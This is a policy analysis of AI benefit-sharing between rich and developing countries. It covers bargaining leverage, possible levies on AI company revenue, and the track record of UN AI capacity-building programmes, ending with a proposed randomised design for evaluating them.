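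Companies and rich states shared more when the other side could withhold something they needed. Indonesia had virus samples, South Africa has rooibos, and China and India could have undermined the ozone treaty. The Cali Fund lacks this leverage because it asks companies to pay for data they can already download for free.

Economists would explain this by each side's alternatives. Suppose a collection of speech recordings would bring a company $10 million, but the company could gather equally good recordings elsewhere for $2 million. It will pay the owner at most $2 million, however valuable the recordings are. If someone has already put them online and the owner cannot prove who copied them, the company need not pay anything.

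James Love, who directs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, makes a similar argument about the pandemic talks in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026). He writes that countries cannot rely on control over pathogens for leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. He adds that tracking who used a sequence may be technically impractical, and that restricting access could slow research needed in an emergency. He would instead apply the duty to share benefits when a company asks a government to authorise or buy its product. The government would not have to prove which data the company used, and the company could not make the sale without accepting the duty.

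Love's argument applies less well to poor countries. A country that refused to authorise a vaccine during a pandemic would harm its own people first, and a manufacturer that had already sold its whole output to richer buyers might not care. The power to block a sale is most useful to governments with large markets, or to a group of governments that act together before an emergency.

### What poorer countries hold in AI

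Many countries supply minerals, data or labour for AI, but this gives them power over the industry only if companies cannot easily replace those supplies.

| What a country may hold | Can companies replace it? | Strength as a lever |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images already online | They have already copied much of it | Very weak |
| Unpublished data, such as speech archives or medical records | Only with difficulty, if the data are rare | Moderate |
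| Labour for labelling data | Quickly, by moving the work or automating it | Weak |
| Critical minerals | Over several years, with new mines and refineries | Strong for a few countries |
| Sites with cheap, reliable power | Yes, in other countries that have them | Moderate for a few countries |
| Customers | No, but companies can do without a small market | Strong for large countries and blocs |
| Cooperation on safety rules | No, once a country can host or copy dangerous systems | Weak now, but likely to grow |

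**Data** most closely resemble genetic resources. The South Centre proposes making training data a "sovereign resource", which is roughly what the biodiversity convention did for plants and microbes. The Cali Fund's record suggests that this would come too late for anything already on the public internet. Developers can rarely say how much one country's text contributed to a model, and may not know which country a text came from.

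Owners of unpublished data are in a better position. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, holds recordings of the Māori language. *Provocation* (2024) describes its licence, which gives access only to organisations that respect Māori values, stay within the consent people gave and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. This works like a Nagoya agreement, except that a community, not a government, sets the terms. But the community's bargaining power depends on how much a company wants to serve the language. Many of the languages that AI handles worst have too few speakers, or speakers who are too poor, to interest a large developer.

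Minerals give a few countries bargaining power. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the United States suspended some export restrictions as part of the truce that followed. China could do this because it refines about 90% of the world's supply. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, raised the price sharply that year by limiting exports. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and much of it is refined in China first. A country that only mines a material has less control over who receives it. Any concession would also go to the mining country, not to the rest of the G77.

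Markets are the most promising lever, for the reason Love gives. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India could demand access to advanced AI, and help with developing its own, in return for access to its customers. They describe India as OpenAI's second-largest market and an important source of growth for Google. Such a threat can be credible. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about a month, and OpenAI changed its privacy practices to return.

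Small countries would have to act together. Suppose a company earns $5 million a year in each of ten countries, and passing a safety test would cost it $8 million. If only one country required the test, the company would leave rather than take it. If all ten required the test and accepted the same result, the company would have $50 million a year at stake and would probably comply. The Tech Global Institute's proposed regional centres for testing imported models could therefore give governments more bargaining power as well as better information. Countries in a region could also ask together for training, local-language support or discounted computing power.

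The greatest obstacle is retaliation by the companies' home governments. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and India abolished its levy on online advertising the same year while it was negotiating with Washington. If Canada and India gave way, Zambia or Bolivia could hardly resist alone. A government that blocks a popular service also has to answer to the citizens who use it, and they may switch to an open-weight model anyway.

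**Cooperation on safety** gives states outside the AI frontier the kind of bargaining power that China and India used in negotiations over the ozone layer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that sharing AI resources could persuade these states to join a safety treaty. Their participation will become more valuable as more of them become able to host a leading developer, and rich countries may then offer more for it. A fund that paid the incremental costs of compliance, such as an inspectorate or monitoring equipment, would fit this case well. Because states would receive only what compliance had cost them, the fund would not reward them for threatening to become havens for dangerous work.

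### What a Cali Fund levy on AI companies would raise

Some AI companies may already fall under the Cali Fund. Sakshi Post's *Now, companies to use data from genetic resources to contribute* (2025) lists scientific and technical services related to genetic sequence data, "including artificial intelligence", among the industries that should pay. The first company to contribute was TierraViva AI, a British firm that paid $1,000. A general levy on AI would be much broader, because it would also cover companies that don't use genetic data.

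OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that it was approaching $70 billion. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's income scaled up to a year, so a fast-growing company's actual sales over the past year are lower. At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1%, the calculation is:

| Company | Revenue | Levy at 0.1% |
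|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised, 2025 | $20 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, annualised, September 2026 (unconfirmed) | $70 billion | $70 million |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all sales in financial year 2025 | about $1.66 trillion | about $1.7 billion |

$70 million would give each of the G77's more than 130 members about $500,000. It would pay for about a hundredth of the Colossus supercomputer, or 2,000 chips. OpenAI would have to give up 10% of its revenue, a hundred times the Cali rate, to buy a public facility the size of Colossus in one year.

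A levy on the five largest American owners of AI chips would raise more than the Cali Fund's target, but only because it would include revenue from businesses such as Amazon's groceries and Meta's advertisements as well as AI. The companies would make the same complaint as the drug industry, with more justification. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but someone would have to decide how much of the income from a search engine or an office program comes from AI. The company would have a strong incentive to choose a low figure.

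The choice between revenue and profit matters even more. OpenAI has been spending more than it earns, so a 1% levy on profit would collect nothing from it. An AI fund that copied the Cali rule and let companies choose between the two would collect from profitable suppliers such as chipmakers but not from some of the best-known laboratories. A levy on revenue would avoid this, though it would take money from companies that have no surplus.

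Wiaterek and Snoeij mention another option, the Windfall Clause, under which a company promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. The promise costs the company little today, so it is easier to obtain. But it would deliver nothing until the company had become enormously rich, and by then the company might be powerful enough to break it.

None of these sums will arrive if payment is voluntary. If the five companies paid the same share of what they owed as the Cali Fund has received of its annual target, they would pay about $18,000 instead of $1.7 billion.

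### Who draws these comparisons, and the objections to them

The campaigners who draw most boldly on the treaties, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, want AI governance to adopt the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The G77 has borrowed the idea that developed countries should provide money and technology to developing ones. The principle of differentiated responsibilities fits AI less well than it fits the climate. Scientists can measure each country's carbon dioxide emissions and the damage they do, but nobody has a comparable measure of the harm AI companies have done to a country such as Malawi. The case for it is stronger if it rests on ability to pay, or on the benefits companies have drawn from other people's data and labour.

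Experts who want a UN-centred system take different lessons. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) compares AI with nuclear safety, climate change, trade, health and transport. Its summary of lessons draws on climate change for scientific assessment and on health for rapid emergency response, but does not mention climate finance or vaccine-sharing. The contributors also warn that governments cannot simply copy older institutions, because AI changes quickly and affects many fields at once.

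*The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise cautions that AI develops faster than climate change, involves more varied actors and affects competition more immediately. If governments began to discuss an AI levy now and took as long as they have over genetic sequences, they would be settling the rules in 2038.

Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that benefit-sharing shifts power at all. In their view, developing countries that gave up genetic resources usually received little of what researchers made from them, and promises to share the benefits of outer space did not stop a few powers from dominating it. They fear that AI benefit-sharing will become another contest for influence between the United States and China. The 2011 influenza framework is a partial exception, but it covered only one disease and a small group of manufacturers. It came about because Indonesia had refused to cooperate.

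*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) gives the most systematic list of objections to sharing AI's benefits. It distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Any of these might be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly, or impossible if the main actors' interests conflict. Sharing might also give dangerous systems to more people. The leading states might block it for strategic reasons, as the United States does when it restricts chip exports, or use it to pressure recipient countries.

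AI differs most clearly from vaccines in how well markets might distribute it. In 2021 a dose that went to London could not go to Lagos, but a company can serve another chatbot user at little cost, and by early 2025 the best-known chatbots were available in most countries. Computing power is more like vaccines, because a chip in Virginia is not available in Lagos and the richest buyers order first. Benefit-sharing rules can therefore add the most in chips and electricity, where supply is scarce, and for people without an internet connection.

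Dennis and colleagues recommend that governments fund basic digital infrastructure and AI applications that serve development goals now, without waiting to resolve every objection, because this spending adds little to the danger from frontier systems. They suggest the Global Dialogue as one possible place to negotiate more ambitious forms of sharing. Its members would first have to find a reason for the United States and its companies to take part, and the strongest one developing countries can offer at present is access to their customers.

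## Do UN-led AI capacity-building programmes work?

Capacity-building meets less resistance than other ways of sharing AI's benefits because it doesn't require a levy or sharing the weights of dangerous models. UN agencies already do a lot of it. They can point to assessments, online courses and long lists of partners, but they have much less evidence on whether governments then enforce better rules or run better services.

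### What the agencies offer

UNESCO's main tool is a questionnaire, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), which governments use to assess how well prepared they are to apply the 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics. It covers areas including laws, schools and technical infrastructure. A national team collects the answers and consults officials, companies, academics and civil society. UNESCO then publishes a country report with recommendations. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* lists a UNESCO project that uses the method in Africa and small island states, with particular attention to gender inequality and discrimination.

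The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has two similar tools, an AI Landscape Assessment and an AI Readiness Assessment. The readiness assessment covers a government's role both as a user of AI in its own services and as the authority that sets conditions for everyone else. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) concentrates on training. Its AI Skills Coalition offers the public courses at all levels on an open platform and has 50 partners from the UN, universities, governments and industry, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

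Two newer projects are meant to connect the rest. One is the AI Resource Hub, which the UN launched on the second day of the Geneva Dialogue (Richardson 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*). A survey had found 508 AI tools in use across the UN system, many of them hard to locate and some duplicates. The hub is a single entry point to these tools, and every UN body may add its own.

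The other is the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. According to GZERO Media's summary, the Advisory Body had proposed a network of centres that would give researchers and social entrepreneurs expertise, training data and computing power, with online courses and fellowships. In the version now being built, governments nominate centres in their own countries and the UN links them. More than 20 countries, including China, had joined by July 2026, and by November the network had 27 centres in five regions.

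| Programme | What the UN counts | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO and UNDP assessments | Countries assessed, reports published | Governments pay for and enforce the recommended rules |
| ITU's AI Skills Coalition | Partners, courses, people trained | Trainees do their jobs better a year later |
| UN AI Resource Hub | Tools listed | Officials find a tool and solve a problem with it |
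| Capacity network | Centres and regions | Countries without a centre get help they could not get before |

The middle column lists outputs, which an agency largely controls, and the right-hand column lists outcomes, which depend on what governments do after the consultants leave.

### One country's path from assessment to law

Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's assessment, in 2023. The country report's recommendations included updating the national AI policy and modernising the data protection law, which dated from 1999. In May 2024 the government published a revised AI policy and sent Congress a bill that would ban some uses of AI and regulate others by level of risk. Later that year Congress passed a new data protection law, due to take effect in December 2026. The law creates an agency that can fine offenders, and under the government's AI bill the same agency would enforce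 the AI rules. The Chamber of Deputies passed the AI bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

Getting an assessment, a policy, a bill and a new regulator in about two years is close to what UNESCO hopes for, but it is uncertain how much credit UNESCO deserves. The data protection bill had been in Congress since 2017, and the AI bill's levels of risk resemble those in the European Union's AI Act. UNESCO probably had most influence on the revised policy, which came within months of the assessment. Even the regulator is only a means, and the first real outcome will come when it makes a company or ministry correct a harmful system.

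Chile was also an easy case because it had an AI policy from 2021, a national AI research centre and experienced lawmakers. The countries the UN most wants to help have few of these advantages. The Secretary-General's report found that 59% of UN members, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024.

### A $3 billion target and $8.6 million in commitments

The Secretary-General's July 2025 financing report sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and connections, little computing power or usable data, and hardly any AI experts. Private investors avoid these countries because they expect poor returns. The report therefore proposes a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, to focus on them. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of these countries obtain what the report calls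 "minimum irreducible" capacity, a basic supply of skills, computing power, data and models, with a national strategy to guide their use. The fund could then close.

António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of that range, in New Delhi in February 2026. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva (2026)). That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon.

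The fund has been about to begin for more than a year. Soon after submitting the report, Guterres gave a speech, published by the United Nations, in which he promised to start consultations with governments and possible donors. On 1 July 2026 he said he would "soon" set out proposals to help countries build capacity. Later that month, Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. On 23 November he told a summit in Barbados that he had proposed it. By then its purpose had grown to include helping countries test the safety of AI in local conditions and languages. Neither WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) nor UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* mentions a pledge.

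Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that his departure comes at a critical moment for AI governance. His successor will inherit a fund with no money. The UN's own tracker, *Objective 5.9*, nevertheless lists the financing task as "Completed", because its only milestone was to submit the report.

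A much smaller fund does exist. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) records $8.6 million in total commitments between the fund's launch in 2023 and March 2026. The donors include nine governments, but not the United States or China. The money also funds work on subjects such as digital identity systems and open-source software. Much of the AI share supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and this includes paying for some participants from developing countries to travel.

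The table converts these sums into AI chips at what the Colossus supercomputer cost per chip, about $35,000 including the building.

| Sum | Amount | Chips it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Cooperation Fund, all purposes, 2023 to March 2026 | $8.6 million | about 250 |
| Proposed Global Fund, lower figure | $1 billion | about 29,000 |
| Proposed Global Fund, upper figure | $3 billion | about 86,000 |
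| Colossus | $7 billion | 200,000 |

America's biggest technology companies expect to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. At that rate, they spend $3 billion in less than two days. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training a single leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027.

The fund aims to provide a minimum, not to compete with those companies. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. A hundred chips for each would cost about $320 million and be enough to adapt existing models to local languages and needs. Even a $1 billion fund would then have about two-thirds of its money left for people, data and electricity. The target is therefore reasonable for that purpose, and the difficulty is finding contributors.

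The report suggests that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions. The report models this on the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. However, governments that adopted that charge made it compulsory for passengers, while the AI version would be voluntary, like payments to the Cali Fund, which is nearly empty. Other options include bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity.

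Funding for these ideas is scarce this year. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, report that Guterres warned in January of the UN's "imminent financial collapse" because of record unpaid contributions, while rich countries were sharply reducing aid. The General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 7%. UNESCO will lose roughly 8% of its funding when the United States leaves at the end of December. It is hard to say how much these cuts affect AI programmes, since voluntary donations pay for a lot of the work, but those donations often come from the same shrinking aid budgets.

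### What the UN can show so far

The financing report, the UN's fullest account of the subject, calls the agencies' programmes "promising" but cites no evaluation of their outcomes. Its only outcome figure for AI training is for a programme run by the German development agency, which teaches officials from other countries to regulate and buy AI systems. The report says, without giving a source, that more than 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The claim is also odd because it credits individuals with something governments do, so five officials from one ministry could count as five successes. A government that sends officials on such a course may well be writing a strategy already, so the training may not be the cause.

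Counts can mislead in simpler ways. The Digital Cooperation Fund supports a set of safeguards for public digital systems such as identity and payments. Its annual report refers in one place to 25 governments "now building against the Framework", but elsewhere says that nine are implementing the safeguards and another 16 have asked for help.

Reviews of UNESCO as a whole offer some indirect evidence. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), written for the UN's external inspectors, the Joint Inspection Unit, found that UNESCO has no central system for tracking its governing bodies' decisions, which weakens accountability. The Unit also reported staffing gaps in field offices and found that UNESCO did not yet systematically use evaluation findings in its planning. UNESCO's own 2023 synthesis of its evaluations found that its evaluation reports were improving in quality,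 but that staff needed better monitoring data and had to use them more. These findings suggest that UNESCO might not notice if its readiness assessments were failing, though they do not show that the assessments are failing.

Other kinds of training for officials can change how a government operates, though the format matters. In Ghana, Azulai, Rasul and colleagues (2020) randomly chose which civil servants would receive training on how to improve their units' work. Individual training improved the culture and performance of their offices, and the effect was still visible months later. Training for whole teams worked less well.

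Cybersecurity is a closer comparison, because it also involves technical threats that change quickly. Dutton and colleagues (2019) found that internet users had fewer problems in countries with more developed cybersecurity arrangements, even after allowing for wealth. But well-run countries may simply do better at both. A randomised trial gives stronger evidence on a narrower question. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated fraudulent emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who had received training had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who had not. Counting how many people completed the course would not have shown how small the effect was.

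Governments may also adopt the right documents and change nothing else. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this "isomorphic mimicry". One of their examples is Uganda, whose anti-corruption laws earned almost full marks from an international assessor while corruption remained widespread. The temptation would grow in AI if debt relief were tied, as the financing report suggests, to milestones such as installing computers, training a set number of professionals or writing a strategy by a deadline. A government could meet all of these milestones without protecting patients from faulty diagnostic systems.

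### Duplication, brain drain and missing electricity

The UN admits that its agencies overlap. UNESCO and UNDP both assess countries' readiness for AI, and United Nations University runs a separate Global AI Network, which has its own capacity-building programme and 72% of its members in the Global South. The same few people in a small ministry may have to answer similar questions for several agencies. The agencies can reply that they work with different ministries and bring different expertise. The Resource Hub should make existing tools easier to find, but it does not oblige anyone to close a redundant programme. It would help more if UNESCO and UNDP accepted each other's assessments.

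Brain drain is a more serious problem for advanced training. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, where companies offer higher pay and better equipment. The financing report recommends incentives for graduates to stay and ways for emigrants to help from a distance. Some evidence suggests that the chance to emigrate can also add to a country's skills. When the United States admitted more Filipino nurses in the 2000s, so many people enrolled in nursing schools that the Philippines gained about nine newly licensed nurses for each one who left, according to the economists Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides. But the Philippines had many private colleges that could expand quickly, and few poor countries have anything similar for AI. Training procurement officers and inspectors carries less risk of brain drain, because their skills are more valuable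 to their own government than to AI laboratories abroad.

Skills are of limited use without electricity and internet access. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and about 600 million Africans have no electricity. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports a World Bank estimate from August that AI could give developing countries a century of development in a decade, but only if they act quickly on power, connectivity and skills. Supporters of the fund can answer that it would pay for some energy and connections, and that a regulator in a capital city can start work before every village is online. This is a good argument for training regulators, but a much weaker one for funding AI services in rural schools and clinics, where spending on power lines first might do more good.

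### Who gains from the training?

Critics also suspect that suppliers and donors benefit more than the countries they help. The financing report gives them some grounds, because it proposes that companies offer cheap or discounted services in return for access to new markets and a supply of skilled workers. A ministry that learns to use one company's cloud on free credits may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. Under the report's proposals, countries would receive such help only on request and in line with their national strategies, but the countries that most need this protection don't have a strategy. The report also favours open-source models, which local developers can adapt without paying for a licence.

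The United Arab Emirates shows how much more money donors can provide when they expect a return. It announced a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa in November 2025, and a year later an official said that more than 10% was "being currently deployed", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). That is over $100 million, at least 11 times what the Digital Cooperation Fund had collected in more than two years. But the UAE's export finance office runs the scheme and may lend African governments money to buy Emirati products. The scheme has received inquiries worth more than $1 billion, but many came from Emirati exporters looking for finance, so they are poor evidence of what African governments want.

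Such loans may still pay for useful data centres, and a country may prefer one to a grant that does not exist. A UN fund's advantage would be independence. The Secretary-General wants recipients to sit on its steering committee beside donors, independent experts to assess each project, and the fund to publish contributions and decisions. These rules would make it harder for donors such as cloud companies, the UAE or China to use training as marketing, but they might also make the fund less attractive to donors.

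### An evaluation that could settle the question

The financing report has a sensible monitoring plan. The fund would publish a yearly report on changes in countries' AI capabilities and development outcomes, and independent evaluators would study projects while they were running. But the plan does not mention a comparison group. Most countries will probably use AI more in four years whether or not the UN helps them. If the fund only compared each country with its own past, it would count that increase as a result of its own work.

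Comparing whole countries would be difficult because there are so few. Suppose 40 governments applied and a lottery chose 20 to receive help first. If a fifth of the other governments developed a working AI regulator without help, the programme would need to raise that share to about three-fifths among those it helped for evaluators to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

A better design would compare public agencies within countries. The UN could recruit 240 agencies, such as hospital authorities, data protection offices and procurement departments, in about 20 countries. Within each country, a lottery would place them in equal groups:

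- 80 agencies whose staff take a course
- 80 that also receive a budget for two specialists, testing equipment and regular advice
- 80 that wait four years and then receive whichever form of help worked better

With groups of this size, evaluators would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of agencies that pass a practical test. They would also learn whether the Group of 77 is right that capacity-building must go beyond "isolated training activities". Making some agencies wait is fair if there isn't enough money to help them all at once.

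The main test should be practical. Evaluators could give each agency an AI system with a hidden fault, such as a diagnostic program that misses a disease in older patients, and see whether staff find the fault before they approve it. They could then check how many of the agency's real AI contracts required testing, how often the agency stopped or corrected a system, how quickly it answered complaints and how many trained staff were still in their jobs. They would also measure effects on patients and claimants, such as wrong diagnoses and wrongly refused benefits. The 22 preparedness indicators in the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries would be a useful starting point. But the assessment relies on public information, which is better evidence that a rule exists than that anyone follows it.

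Evaluators should measure all of this before the programme begins, after 18 months and after four years. The 18-month results would show whether people had learned anything, and the four-year results would show whether the agencies had kept their specialists once outside funding ended. The evaluators should publish their plan in advance and report to someone other than the agency that runs the courses.

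This design could understate the programme's effect, because trained officials may pass on what they learn to colleagues in the waiting agencies. It also cannot test the effect of a national law, because a law applies to every agency at once. Evaluators would instead have to compare countries that UNESCO assessed early with similar countries that it assessed later, which would provide weaker evidence.

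One percent of a $1 billion fund would provide $10 million for this work, more than the Digital Cooperation Fund has collected for all its projects. A foundation could pay for a smaller trial now. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) reports that Badr Jafar, the UAE's envoy for business and philanthropy, spoke at a meeting during this year's General Assembly and listed independent evaluation among the things philanthropy should fund because others will not.
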